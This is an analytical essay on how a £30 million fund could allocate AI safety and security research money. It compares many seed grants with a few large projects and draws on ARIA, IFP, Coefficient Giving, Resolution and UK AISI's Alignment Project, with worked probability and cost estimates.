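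The expected number of successes is still 1.2, but the successes cluster, with several if the premise is true and none if it is false. This matters to a funder who needs one working solution, though not to one who values each additional success equally.

A little variety recovers much of the loss. If thirty seeds depend on one premise and thirty on another, unrelated one, each with a 0.6 probability of being true, the chance of at least one success rises to 62%. Three premises raise it to 65%. The fund should therefore be able to name two or three assumptions that could each fail without ruining the whole portfolio, but it doesn't need sixty different ideas. Targeted projects can share a premise too, which lowers their chance of at least one success from 58% to 48%, but a shared premise is much easier to notice among only three projects.

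Scherer warns that one organisation's attempts are likely to be related, since it will favour some technical approaches over others. The same is true of a field with one dominant funder. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says that it and its main donor account for a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and that other funders can correct its blind spots. It gives the example of technical safety research, which became more worthwhile as AI systems improved. Coefficient Giving was slow to act on this and was still catching up in 2025, but a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some of the work.

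The article appeals for more donors, so it stresses the need for them. Still, a grant-maker gains little by inventing a mistake of its own, and the one described here is specific. The mistake also shows a problem with Karnofsky's preference for a few decision-makers. They may judge each grant better than a committee would, but their errors affect the whole portfolio.

OpenAI made a similar argument about shared premises in February 2026, when it explained its $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's fund for independent research. In a statement reported by Business Today, the company said that independent teams should test "diverse assumptions" and that some research should matter even if today's dominant methods don't scale. OpenAI also said that its money wouldn't affect how the project chooses its grants. This prevents the company from steering the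 research towards its own products, but it also means that the contribution funds more grants without adding another organisation to choose them.

For a £30 million fund, what the large funders already support may matter more than how many grants it makes. Suppose they have paid for sixty seed grants that all depend on the same premise, which gives the field a 52% chance of a success. Another sixty on that premise would raise the chance to 59%. Twenty on an unrelated premise would instead raise it to 66%, for a third of the money. The unrelated premise only has to be neglected and as plausible as the first.

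### Defences that must all hold

Parallel approaches are alternatives, so one success is enough, but many security problems are solved only if several defences all work. A thief who wants a model's weights might break into the network, bribe an employee, tamper with a supplier's hardware, walk into the data centre, or trick the model's own software agents into sending the files out. The company has to block all five routes because the thief needs only one.

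If each of the five defences holds with probability 0.9, and the thief tries them all, the weights stay safe with probability 0.9^5, or 0.59. If one of the five holds with probability only 0.3, that probability falls to 0.20. Making the other four perfect would raise it only to 0.30. A thief who knows the weakest route and has one attempt succeeds 70% of the time, however good the other defences are.

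Some security layers do back each other up. If an attacker must get past two independent filters that each stop 70% of attacks, the filters together stop 91%, and the formula for parallel approaches applies again. So the first thing to establish about any set of defences is whether an attacker has to beat all of them or just one.

Suppose that every £6 million spent on defending one of the thief's five routes halves the chance that the defence fails. The table shows the probability that all five defences hold under different ways of spending the fund's £30 million.

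| How the fund spends £30 million | Four defences at 0.9, one at 0.3 | All five at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| £6 million on each | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Everything on one strong defence | 0.22 | – |
| Everything on one weak defence | 0.64 | 0.008 |
| Each £6 million to whichever is weakest at the time | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Spending everything on the weak defence does nearly as well as the best plan when there is only one weak defence, but is almost useless when there are five. An equal spread has the opposite problem. Only the last plan works in both cases, and to follow it the fund would have to find out which defence is weakest and check again after each improvement. Hiring people to attempt all five routes would cost a small part of £30 million.

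An open call for seed grants probably wouldn't even spread the money equally. Researchers apply to work on what interests them, and attacks on AI models are more interesting than staff vetting or door locks. If nobody applies to work on the weak defence and the money goes to the other four, the probability reaches only 0.25. The fund should therefore reserve money for each route before it looks at applications, with the most for the weakest. Brilliant work on a route that was already well defended may count as an academic success, but the thief will use a less protected route.

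The table assumes that money reliably buys improvement. If nobody knows how to fix the weak defence, there is again a case for funding parallel approaches, all aimed at that one layer. Three targeted projects, each with a 25% chance of raising the defence from 0.3 to 0.9, would lift the overall probability from 0.20 to 0.42 on average. Sixty independent seed grants, each with a 2% chance of achieving the same improvement, would lift it to 0.47. If the fund aimed either plan at a defence that already stood at 0.9, the overall probability couldn't exceed 0.22, even if every project succeeded.

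## Choosing and running a few large projects

Suppose the £30 million fund decides to put £10 million into a single project. It has to pick a problem, write down what would count as solving it and what that would cost, find a leader, arrange independent tests, appoint a manager who can end the project, and plan for someone to use the result. The order matters because, for example, a fund that starts with a leader usually ends up with whatever problem that leader already works on.

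### Picking the problem and writing the specification

Fixing the weakest defence first is a good rule, but that defence may have many parts that need work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, faced this choice in May 2026, when it offered £20 million for software with mathematically proven security. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA asked for components that attackers must get past, that protect many other systems, and that somebody could realistically install. One of its examples is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A single flaw in an SSH program can give an attacker control of millions of machines.

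A specification for that project would describe the attacker, here a stranger who can send any data to the login program. It would list what must never happen, such as the stranger getting in. It would also state the project's assumptions, so that nobody mistakes a proof about the login program for a proof about the whole server.

The fund should also check how much of the damage a perfect result would prevent. ARIA estimates that 30% to 40% of cyber-attack losses don't depend on phishing, other trickery or compromised suppliers, so flawless software would still leave more than half of the losses. ARIA's claim that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year is less useful, because ARIA got that figure by doubling an estimate of global losses in 2020, based on a projection it calls naive.

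An open call for ideas is the main alternative to choosing the problem in-house. It is better at finding problems the fund's staff have never heard of, but it takes up staff time. When Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call in January 2026, it explained in *Request for Proposals* that it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves.

The budget should cover testing and adoption from the start, because a team that is running late will cut those first. ARIA reserved £2 million to £3 million of its £20 million, or 10% to 15%, for independent attackers. At that rate, the fund's £10 million project would spend £1 million to £1.5 million on attackers. It might set aside the same amount for the first users' costs and £0.5 million for changes to the specification, leaving about £7 million for engineers and computing. Computing might cost more than a funder used to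 paying salaries would expect. ARIA tells each team to budget up to £200,000 for every eight-week cycle, or up to £1.4 million over seven cycles, which is nearly half of a typical £3 million award.

A detailed specification can go out of date before the team meets it. Most of the weapons projects Klein studied changed engines during development, which suggests that it is risky to fix too much too early. As a compromise, ARIA fixes the timetable but lets the target change. Its teams build for six weeks, face attackers for one, and spend the last week reviewing the results and agreeing a new target with ARIA's staff.

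### Finding a leader for a finished plan

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, writes project plans before looking for people to carry them out. *The Launch Sequence* (2025) proposes 16 AI projects that IFP thought companies wouldn't build quickly enough. Seven concern security, including one to protect American AI developers from hostile governments.

In January 2026 IFP opened the scheme to anyone with an idea, including people who don't want to lead the project. Applicants send a pitch of 200 to 400 words. If IFP likes it, an author writes an outline and then a plan of under 2,000 words, with help from IFP's staff and outside experts. IFP pays the author $10,000 for this work, which takes 8 to 14 weeks, then introduces the author to donors and helps recruit a project leader. Someone who only supplies the idea gets $1,000 if IFP publishes a plan based on it. Ten plans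 would cost a fund $100,000 in fees plus staff time, probably less than one £0.5 million seed grant, so a fund could compare projects cheaply before choosing one.

*The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, is one of the original 16. Programs in the older languages C and C++ can read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory that they should leave alone, and attackers exploit this. Such errors account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, according to estimates in IFP's summary of the proposal. *The Great Refactor* proposes using AI to translate important open-source software into Rust, a language that prevents most of them. A focused research organisation, meaning a new non-profit set up for this one task, would do the work. IEEE Spectrum's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software* reports a goal of 100 million lines by 2030 and a cost of $100 million, which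 the project still had to raise.

That is $1 a line, which leaves little for human checking. According to IEEE Spectrum, AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with human oversight. The goal amounts to 20,000 programs of that size. If an engineer spent a week on each, checking would take about 430 person-years, which at $200,000 a year would use up most of the budget. Better AI models may need less oversight, but somebody will still have to maintain the translated code, and few programmers know Rust well.

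By January 2026, IFP and other donors had given Herbie Bradley grants to look into founding the non-profit. Other funders are already paying for different approaches. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) describes a $5 million award to researchers at four universities from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research funder. Their work is part of a programme called TRACTOR, which combines AI with older methods of analysing code. The field is therefore pursuing different approaches in parallel, even though a donor to The Great Refactor would be backing only one.

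The argument for IFP's method is that good plans and people who can run them are easier to find separately. In an ordinary grant competition, each applicant has to notice what a field lacks, design a project to supply it and run that project. Suppose one researcher in ten has a plan worth £10 million, one in ten could run such a project, and the two are unrelated. Then only one in a hundred has both. To make three awards, a fund would need to search 300 people, which in a small specialty might be everyone. If it looked for plans and leaders separately, it would find ten of each among the first hundred.

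But people who think of a project often know things that a short plan leaves out, such as which shortcuts would ruin it. They may also work harder on it and know better what to change when the first version fails. IFP partly accepts this, since it says it is especially interested in authors who would consider leading their projects. When it reported on the first 16 proposals in January 2026, the people it named as carrying projects forward were the proposals' own authors. Matching projects with leaders who didn't propose them therefore has no public record of success yet, though this isn't a fair test of IFP's matching service, which was only then launching.

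The separation probably works best when the plan can define a good result exactly. For example, a translated software library should do what the original did, so a capable stranger could take over the project and others could tell whether it was going well. When the goal of the research will change as people learn more, the funder is relying mostly on the leader's judgement.

### Choosing the leader first

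Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant on that second kind of reasoning. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

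The foundation's two main reasons are that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and that a wave of new donors may soon want organisations ready to use their money. It has also made approval easier, so a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. A $10 million grant for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. Fast decisions help teams that are hiring, but a second person who hurriedly reviews only the investigator's case may miss the problems the investigator missed.

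The $160 million went to Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) says the non-profit began in June 2026, about a month before it announced the money. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Before anyone trains a far more capable AI, it wants good reasons to expect that the AI will be safe. In its launch statement, Resolution says it will pursue several lines of theory and experiment, any of which could fail, and use AI to do much of the research.

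Its founders argue that one organisation will make faster progress than many because the ideas depend on each other. For example, researchers might use a theory of how AI models learn to decide when to intervene in training, but they might need a different line of research to work out what behaviour to aim for. If separate groups shared results only every six months, they would have few chances to combine them before very powerful AI arrived. A large organisation can also spread the cost of the strong security that AI companies may demand before giving outsiders access to unreleased models.

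Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and the researchers' computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

The second part of the grant therefore depends on whether Resolution can use more money, and the announcement doesn't tie it to a research result. This is partly reasonable, because new theories rarely arrive on schedule and requiring one by a deadline would encourage bad work. But an organisation can hire forty good researchers and still pursue the wrong ideas. Coefficient Giving could have asked outside experts to judge, before releasing the $52 million, whether any line of research had become more promising.

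Resolution isn't quite a targeted project, since it has many possible solutions and no single test. The grant concentrates money in one recipient with one funder, but not in one approach. Irving's research directors will have considerable freedom over hiring and research in their own areas, which should preserve some variety. They all share the premise that AI can speed up this kind of research enough to matter, though Resolution says it isn't confident that this will happen in time.

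The Alignment Project gives awards of £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today, so $160 million (about £120 million) could pay for at least 120 of them. Those teams would disagree with each other more freely and wouldn't all depend on Irving's choice of directors. But each would have to find computing, security and experienced colleagues, and few could wait years for a result. Coefficient Giving also used to favour starting small. Its AI governance call normally offered new grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and discouraged new organisations with several broad aims. The reasons for that caution were that a funder learns from a first grant and a new organisation does better with a narrow mission. Governance is a different programme with different costs, but these reasons seem to apply to alignment research too.

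Resolution's results so far concern hiring, and nobody could reasonably expect research results after a few months. In an advertisement for a chief operating officer in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution reported that it had merged with the research group Timaeus, found an office and was approaching 30 staff. It aims for 40 to 80 within two years of its launch.

### What a tested solution can mean

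A targeted project is supposed to be based on study and be tested, but people in security use "tested" to mean at least three different things.

Mathematical proof gives the strongest guarantee but covers the least. Engineers write a precise statement of what a program may do, then prove that the program never does anything else. A small, separate program checks every step of the proof, so engineers can use an AI they don't trust to search for one. If the proof is right and its assumptions hold, no attacker can find an input that breaks the stated rule.

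Software is rarely proved correct because doing so takes so much work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or around 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, proving The Great Refactor's 100 million lines correct would take about 290,000 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI will change this. It cites a 2025 test in which AI models produced verified programs from 82% of the specifications in one programming language, but only 27% in another. The models were given the specifications, so the result provides little evidence about whether AI can decide what a program should do.

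A proof is also most likely to mislead there. ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete or leave out a real route of attack, and that the hardware or software beneath the program may not behave as the proof assumes. For example, a proof that a login program never admits a stranger doesn't help if an employee gives the stranger a password.

A trial by independent attackers can expose these gaps. DARPA's HACMS programme showed that vehicles running formally verified software, including a helicopter that could carry a crew, could withstand determined attacks by professionals. ARIA has built the same check into its call. One independent organisation, the red team, will attack the work of all three to six "blue teams", and no organisation can serve on both sides. The red team can watch the software being built, so it won't have to spend its week of attacks learning how the program works.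 But if the attackers fail to break in, they may only have run out of time, so a report is much more informative if it lists what they tried. Defences that pass fixed tests may also fail against an attacker who adapts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated network that withstood every attempt by one OpenAI model but failed every time against two newer ones.

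Use in the field also tests whether people will put up with the defence. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), an American non-profit, supports memory-safe replacements for widely used programs. One replaces sudo, the command that lets an ordinary user act as an administrator. It became the default in Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, in late 2025, according to ISRG's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026). Millions of users now depend on it, so serious faults in everyday use should come to light quickly. A lack of known break-ins would be weaker evidence of security, because attackers may not have tried or may have succeeded unnoticed.

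For the £10 million project, the best combination of tests depends on the problem. A login program is small enough to justify a proof and an attack trial before any user relies on it. A system that watches AI agents for suspicious behaviour has no complete specification to prove, so its evaluation has to rely more on attack trials and cautious use in the field. The funder should write down which kind of test it will use before it awards the money, because a team that fails the attack trial will be tempted to cite its satisfied users instead.

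Requiring a test also has a drawback, because it favours work that is easy to test. Some of the most valuable security research is hard to test because it changes what people think the problem is. A fund that wants that kind of research should pay for it with grants that have no pass mark.

### A manager who can stop the work

In the programme-manager model, which ARIA took largely from DARPA, a funder hires a technical expert for a few years and gives that person a goal and a budget. The manager chooses several teams whose work fits together, meets them often, moves money between them and stops what isn't working. At ARIA, outside experts review proposals, but the programme director decides which to fund and has to justify the decision to colleagues.

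The power to stop projects early is valuable even if the manager sometimes stops good ones. Suppose that each £10 million project has a 25% chance of success, and that a test after the first £4 million identifies two-thirds of those that will fail. The manager stops half of all projects and saves £6 million each time, so a project costs £7 million on average. The fund's £30 million then pays for about 4.3 projects instead of three, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.75 to 1.07. If the manager also stops a fifth of the projects that would have succeeded, the expected number is still 0.90. Stopping projects early gives better results than completing them all unless the manager wrongly stops more than about a third of the good ones.

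Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59 million programme, is an example of a manager using this power. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check the actions of other AI systems against a mathematical model of the world. Success in a few demanding uses, such as balancing an electricity grid, would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such a gatekeeper. One part would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would try out the results.

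For the training work, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. It offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the competition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon do what the £18 million was meant to achieve, and that he would more likely than not pick no winner.

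Even so, Dalrymple hadn't thought of cancelling until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. A manager who has spent a year preparing a competition may not think of abandoning it. The fund should name someone outside the project whose job includes asking at every review whether to stop it.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of trials in areas such as energy and turned to cybersecurity, although it let the existing trials finish. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, became its director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA gives the rapid progress of AI as a reason for the move to cybersecurity. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and says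 that the £18 million went to the mathematical tools.

The £20 million cybersecurity call is the main result of this change. Each blue team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and all the projects must end by November 2027. ARIA planned to choose the first teams by the end of July 2026 and start work in September. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still listed the announcement of the successful teams as due in the coming months, and applications remained open. There are no public attack reports yet from which to judge the approach.

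ARIA deserves credit for moving £18 million before spending it, but this was an easier decision than most. No winning team had hired staff, and ARIA moved the money because of progress elsewhere, so nobody had to admit that a project had failed. Much of the burden fell on the teams that had spent months on proposals. We don't yet know whether ARIA would stop a blue team halfway through.

A committee of reviewers is the usual alternative to a strong manager. It changes course more slowly, but makes the programme less dependent on one person's forecast. The programme moved £18 million because of Dalrymple's forecast, and if AI progress had stalled in 2026, it would have lacked the specialised AI it decided not to build. A committee also suits a funder that can't recruit an expert willing to leave research for three years. A weak manager with full powers is probably worse than either a strong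 manager or a committee.

### Getting someone to use the result

Many technically successful projects end with a report and some software that nobody installs. The fund can reduce this risk by finding a future user before it approves the specification. For the login program, it might ask two hosting companies what they would need before switching, including how much slower the new program could be and who would fix it five years from now.

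ARIA gives its teams access to infrastructure operators for this purpose, and a believable path to adoption is one of its tests of success. Teams own what they build, but if they haven't taken steps to use or sell it within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software openly. DARPA tied extra funding after its AI Cyber Challenge to measurable adoption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* (2025).

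The Great Refactor would have a harder time, because it would ask volunteers to replace code they wrote and understand. If the maintainers refuse a translation, there will be two versions to look after, and most users will probably stay with the old one. Some users may be ready to switch. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026), a post first published on Ubuntu's forum, calls the case for Rust clear and says rewriting old code has long been expensive and risky. If Ubuntu and others pay for translation themselves, a donor might do more good by paying maintainers to review and adopt the results.

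Leaving adoption until later is easier to justify for basic tools than for a £10 million project meant to produce a working defence. Basic tools often find uses that nobody planned, which is why ARIA requires its mathematical tools to be open for anyone to build on. Involving a user early does carry a risk, because the user will ask for whatever suits its own systems and the team may end up building a product for one company.

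### How large projects go wrong

Some projects become too large to stop because staff have moved house, a minister has opened the building, and the funder's reputation depends on the outcome. Closing an institution such as the AI Biosecurity Lab is harder than ending a contract. Two bad signs are that nobody involved can name a result that would make them give up, and that later payments depend on how fast the project has grown. Coefficient Giving would find it painful to withdraw from Resolution because it is the only funder and $52 million depends partly on hiring, although Resolution hopes to raise money from others. The £30 million fund could make stopping easier by holding back enough of each £10 million award to pay staff for six months after a project closes.

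A project can also meet a specification that nobody needs. One early sign is that only the team and the funder have commented on the specification. Another is that potential users are polite about the project but won't say when they would install it. By then the team may appear to be making progress because it is proving increasingly impressive things about a component that attackers ignore.

Milestones that change to fit the results are harder to spot, because good projects change their milestones too. ARIA's teams will choose a new target every eight weeks, which lets them respond to what they learn but also lets a struggling team choose something easier. A fund can more often tell which of these happened if it records the old target, the date of the change and the reason next to the new target. ARIA did this for the programme as a whole by leaving the original plan online. It is suspicious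 when a change follows a failed test, or when reports start to count staff, papers or lines of code instead of the result the project promised.

Large projects can also leave other approaches short of staff. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could found new groups. Its first recruits came from Timaeus and from the AI Security Institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. Resolution also doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of training, so it will do little to replace the experienced researchers it hires.

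Some of those researchers may achieve more together, so the number who moved doesn't measure the loss. A fund can ask a large applicant where its first twenty recruits would come from and what they would otherwise be doing. If most would leave other AI security teams, the £10 million buys less new work than the budget suggests, and part of it might be better spent on salaries for people entering the field.

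## Running a broad round of seed grants

The £30 million fund's other plan is to make sixty awards of £0.5 million each. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has already run a very similar round, the first of its Alignment Project, which gave about £27 million to 60 projects, or £450,000 each on average. That round and a few smaller programmes show how a funder defines the scope, sets the award size, invites and judges applications, pays and supports the winners, and collects their results.

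### Scope and award size

A funder can invite any good idea within a field, or it can name the problems it wants people to work on. UK AISI's first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, was almost fully open. The 20 winners listed in its *Strengthening AI resilience* include teams working on secure ways to run AI models, AI in judicial decisions, and risk training for union workers.

DARPA set up AI Forge, a programme for American universities, with the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of basic research. The programme specifies the problems that universities can apply to work on. According to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the list of challenges came out of a workshop with eight AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from defence, intelligence and other government bodies, and each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge.

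If a fund names the problems it wants solved, reviewers can compare attempts at the same problem, which is much easier than comparing a courtroom study with a telecoms study. The fund can also reserve money for the weakest defence. But AI companies will list problems they already know about. The *Request for Proposals* for AI security from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds emerging technologies, is a reasonable compromise. It lists topics but accepts other ideas within the field if they meet a much higher standard. The £30 million fund could similarly keep £6 million, or twelve awards, for problems that aren't on its list.

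The table compares the rounds. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Round | Total | Awards | Range | Average | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | £4m (planned) | 20 | up to £200,000 | at most £200,000 | over 300 |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | – | £50,000–£200,000 | – | over 100 in three months |
| Alignment Project | £27m | 60 | £50,000–£1m | £450,000 | over 800 |
| AI Safety Fund, second group | over $5m | 11 | $350,000–$600,000 | over $450,000 | over 100 |
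| Foresight Institute | $4.5m–$5.5m a year | – | $10,000 to over $300,000 | – | – |
| AI Forge | – | "several" a year | $750,000 to $3m or more | – | – |

The planned total for the Systemic Safety Grants comes from *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, a statement by DSIT, the British science department. The Alignment Project's £27 million may include computing credits as well as cash. Foresight's total may also cover grants outside security.

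AI companies and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs the fund, lists the winners in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The range in the table comes from the fund's biosecurity and cybersecurity funding calls, but the eleven awards also include grants from two other calls.

AI Forge capped budgets in its first cycle at $1.5 million (about £1.1 million), which is borderline for a seed grant. As of August 2026, it listed no active projects.

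If £0.5 million supports three senior researchers for two years, £200,000 supports one for about two and a half years, and £50,000 supports one for seven months. Seven months is enough to check whether somebody else's safeguard works, but probably not to invent a new one.

### From 800 applications to 60 awards

The Alignment Project accepted applications from 30 July to 10 September 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked each team for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, plus the team's most relevant earlier work. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff checked that applicants were eligible, then judged the applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, likely use of the results, and the team, and shortlisted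 101.

The timetable allowed one week for reviewing applications. Even with only one reader per application, ten readers would each have had to read sixteen a day. At that pace, they could reject obviously weak proposals but might not take a second look at a strange idea that needed one.

Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full application with a "research sponsor", who helped them improve the plan and budget. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria, which gives some protection against one organisation's blind spots. The institute funded 60 projects.

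The institute rejected about 87% of applicants based on 1,200 words and a track record. It then rejected only 41% of those who submitted full proposals. A funder copying this procedure should put its best people on the first stage rather than save them for the final panel.

The institute planned to announce its decisions by 19 November. The government announced the awards, which went to winners in eight countries, on 20 February 2026 in DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some teams may have heard earlier, but a small organisation that had planned to hire in December could have struggled over the winter.

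The fund launched with £15 million, and OpenAI, Microsoft and others contributed the other £12 million. At the average award, £12 million pays for about 27 projects. According to Business Today, OpenAI said its share let the institute support more projects that the institute had already vetted. A funder that keeps a ranked list of good applications it couldn't afford can therefore spend late donations almost at once. In its *RFP* (2024), the AI Safety Fund asked applicants for permission to show strong proposals to other donors, which could have the same effect.

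In February 2026 both the institute and the science department promised a second round that summer, but it didn't happen. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason. One possible explanation is that members of the institute's alignment team left for Resolution. The extra £120 million that the institute received in October could pay for several more rounds.

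### Panels, lotteries and regranting

The Systemic Safety Grants relied heavily on outside experts. More than 150 reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20. The first stage alone used more than seven reviewers for every grant awarded.

It isn't clear that so much reviewing improves the choice. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that reviewers who score the same proposal agree only slightly or not at all, and that training them makes little difference. Their rankings predict later citations weakly at best. Reviewers may be able to separate good proposals from flawed ones, but they have trouble ranking the good ones.

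This is the main argument for a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. If reviewers couldn't rank the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted teams, choosing 60 at random would have produced equally good projects on average. If they could identify the best 20, the institute could have funded those and drawn the other 40 at random.

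People also hope that a lottery will help risky ideas, which panels tend to mark down, but whether it does depends on when the draw happens. Schweiger and colleagues describe a study that found the European Research Council, a large funder of basic research, was biased against applicants with a history of high-risk work. The bias arose mainly in the first stage, when panel members read a short description and a CV. Most of the effect of such a bias would have come before the Alignment Project had its shortlist. A fund that wants unusual ideas could have the first readers judge the idea without seeing the CV, and check the team later.

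Awarding security grants by random draw adds two complications. Somebody still has to check every winner for links to hostile governments and for research that could help attackers. The draw could also pick ten teams that rely on the same assumption, which the fund can avoid by sorting the shortlist into groups by assumption and drawing from each group.

Regranting removes the panel. A fund gives several people a budget each, and each person makes awards on their own judgement. The online platform Manifund works this way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund active in AI safety, does something similar. According to one of its temporary grantmakers, in a discussion of a Coefficient Giving post, the fund hires them for a month or two. They move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money.

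A regranter can fund an idea within days, even if nine other experts dislike it. But regranters mostly hear from people they already know, and if the regranters all come from one community, their awards will reflect its assumptions. Some of the £30 million fund's regranters should therefore be people from outside AI safety, such as a chip engineer or a bank's head of security. The fund should also bar all regranters from funding their own employers.

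The fund could combine methods. It could award forty grants through a panel, with a draw for borderline cases, and give five regranters £2 million each to award the other twenty. A regranter with poor judgement would then waste at most 7% of the money.

### Payment, support and results

The Challenge Fund originally paid winners only when they had finished. After three months of feedback from potential applicants, UK AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. A team now spends its own money for a month, reports on its milestones, and gets the money back.

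This still favours rich institutions. A team with £0.5 million for a year spends about £42,000 a month. If each repayment arrives a month after the end of the month it covers, the team needs about £83,000 of its own money. A university can cover that, but a new non-profit with three staff often can't. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional circumstances, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

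Paying in advance risks losing money if a team collapses or spends it on something else. Paying quarterly limits the loss to £125,000 per team, which seems an acceptable risk for being able to fund new organisations at all. The fund could still pay universities in arrears. It should probably ask for quarterly reports too, because monthly reports from sixty teams would come to 720 a year, too many to read properly.

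Small teams often need computing power or advice more than extra cash. The Alignment Project offers both, through Amazon's cloud service and the institute's own researchers. AI Forge tells applicants to leave cloud computing costs out of their main budget and estimate their computing needs separately. It also requires the lead researcher to spend at least 20% of their time on the project, which should discourage eminent professors from lending their names to other people's applications.

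At the end of a grant, the institute reviews a final report on the findings and checks whether the team delivered what it agreed to. AI Forge teams work for twelve months, then demonstrate their results to the programme's governing council and share their work under a permissive open-source licence. The AI Safety Fund also prefers open publication, but it lets teams restrict access to dangerous results and requires a plan for handling unexpected discoveries. Every AI security round needs such a plan, because a small project could easily find a working attack on a system that millions of people use.

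Most of the sixty projects will probably lead to little, so the fund should at least learn why. It could hold back the last 5% of each award until the team has written two pages on what it tried and what didn't work. Journals rarely publish that information, and it could save the next team a year.

### What selection costs

Suppose choosing and supervising each award takes £50,000 of staff time, including time spent on rejected applicants. Sixty awards then cost £3 million to run, or 10% of the fund, and three cost £0.15 million. If this money comes out of the £30 million, each of the sixty awards shrinks to £0.45 million. When b, the exponent of the return curve, is between 0.7 and 0.9, sixty awards are between 1.3 and 2.5 times as good as three before these costs, and between 1.2 and 2.3 times as good after them.

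That comparison is a little unfair to the sixty, because nobody should award £10 million after only £50,000 of study. A fund making three awards could spend the same £3 million on investigating them, at £1 million each. If careful choice matters as much as Bertolotti and colleagues suggest, that could be worth the money.

Schweiger and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that applicants bear 85% of the cost of a grant competition, while reviewers and panels account for 10% and administration for 5%. In those proportions, a competition that cost the funder £3 million would also take up £17 million worth of applicants' time. The studies they reviewed suggest that writing one proposal takes 25 to 50 days, though these figures rely on researchers' own reports.

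If all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project had written full proposals, the work would have taken 20,000 to 40,000 days. At £400 a day, that is £8 million to £16 million, or 30% to 59% of the money awarded. An evaluation of Horizon 2020, the European Union's former research programme, gave a similar estimate for the cost of writing applications, 30% to 50% of its funding.

The short first stage avoided most of this. If it took each team three days, and the 101 shortlisted teams then spent 25 to 50 days each, the total falls to 4,900 to 7,500 days, worth £2 million to £3 million. Even this estimate may be too high, since the shortlisted teams had only four weeks.

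A funder can use the success rate and award size to work out how much effort to ask of applicants. At a success rate of 7.5%, like the Alignment Project's, a £0.5 million award is worth £37,500 to the average applicant, or 94 days of work. A £50,000 award is worth £3,750, or about nine days. If applicants spend longer than that, their time costs more than the awards are worth. In a computer science call described by Schweiger and colleagues, 1,090 applicants competed for two awards worth $120,000 in total, so the call made a net loss if the average application cost more than $110 to write.

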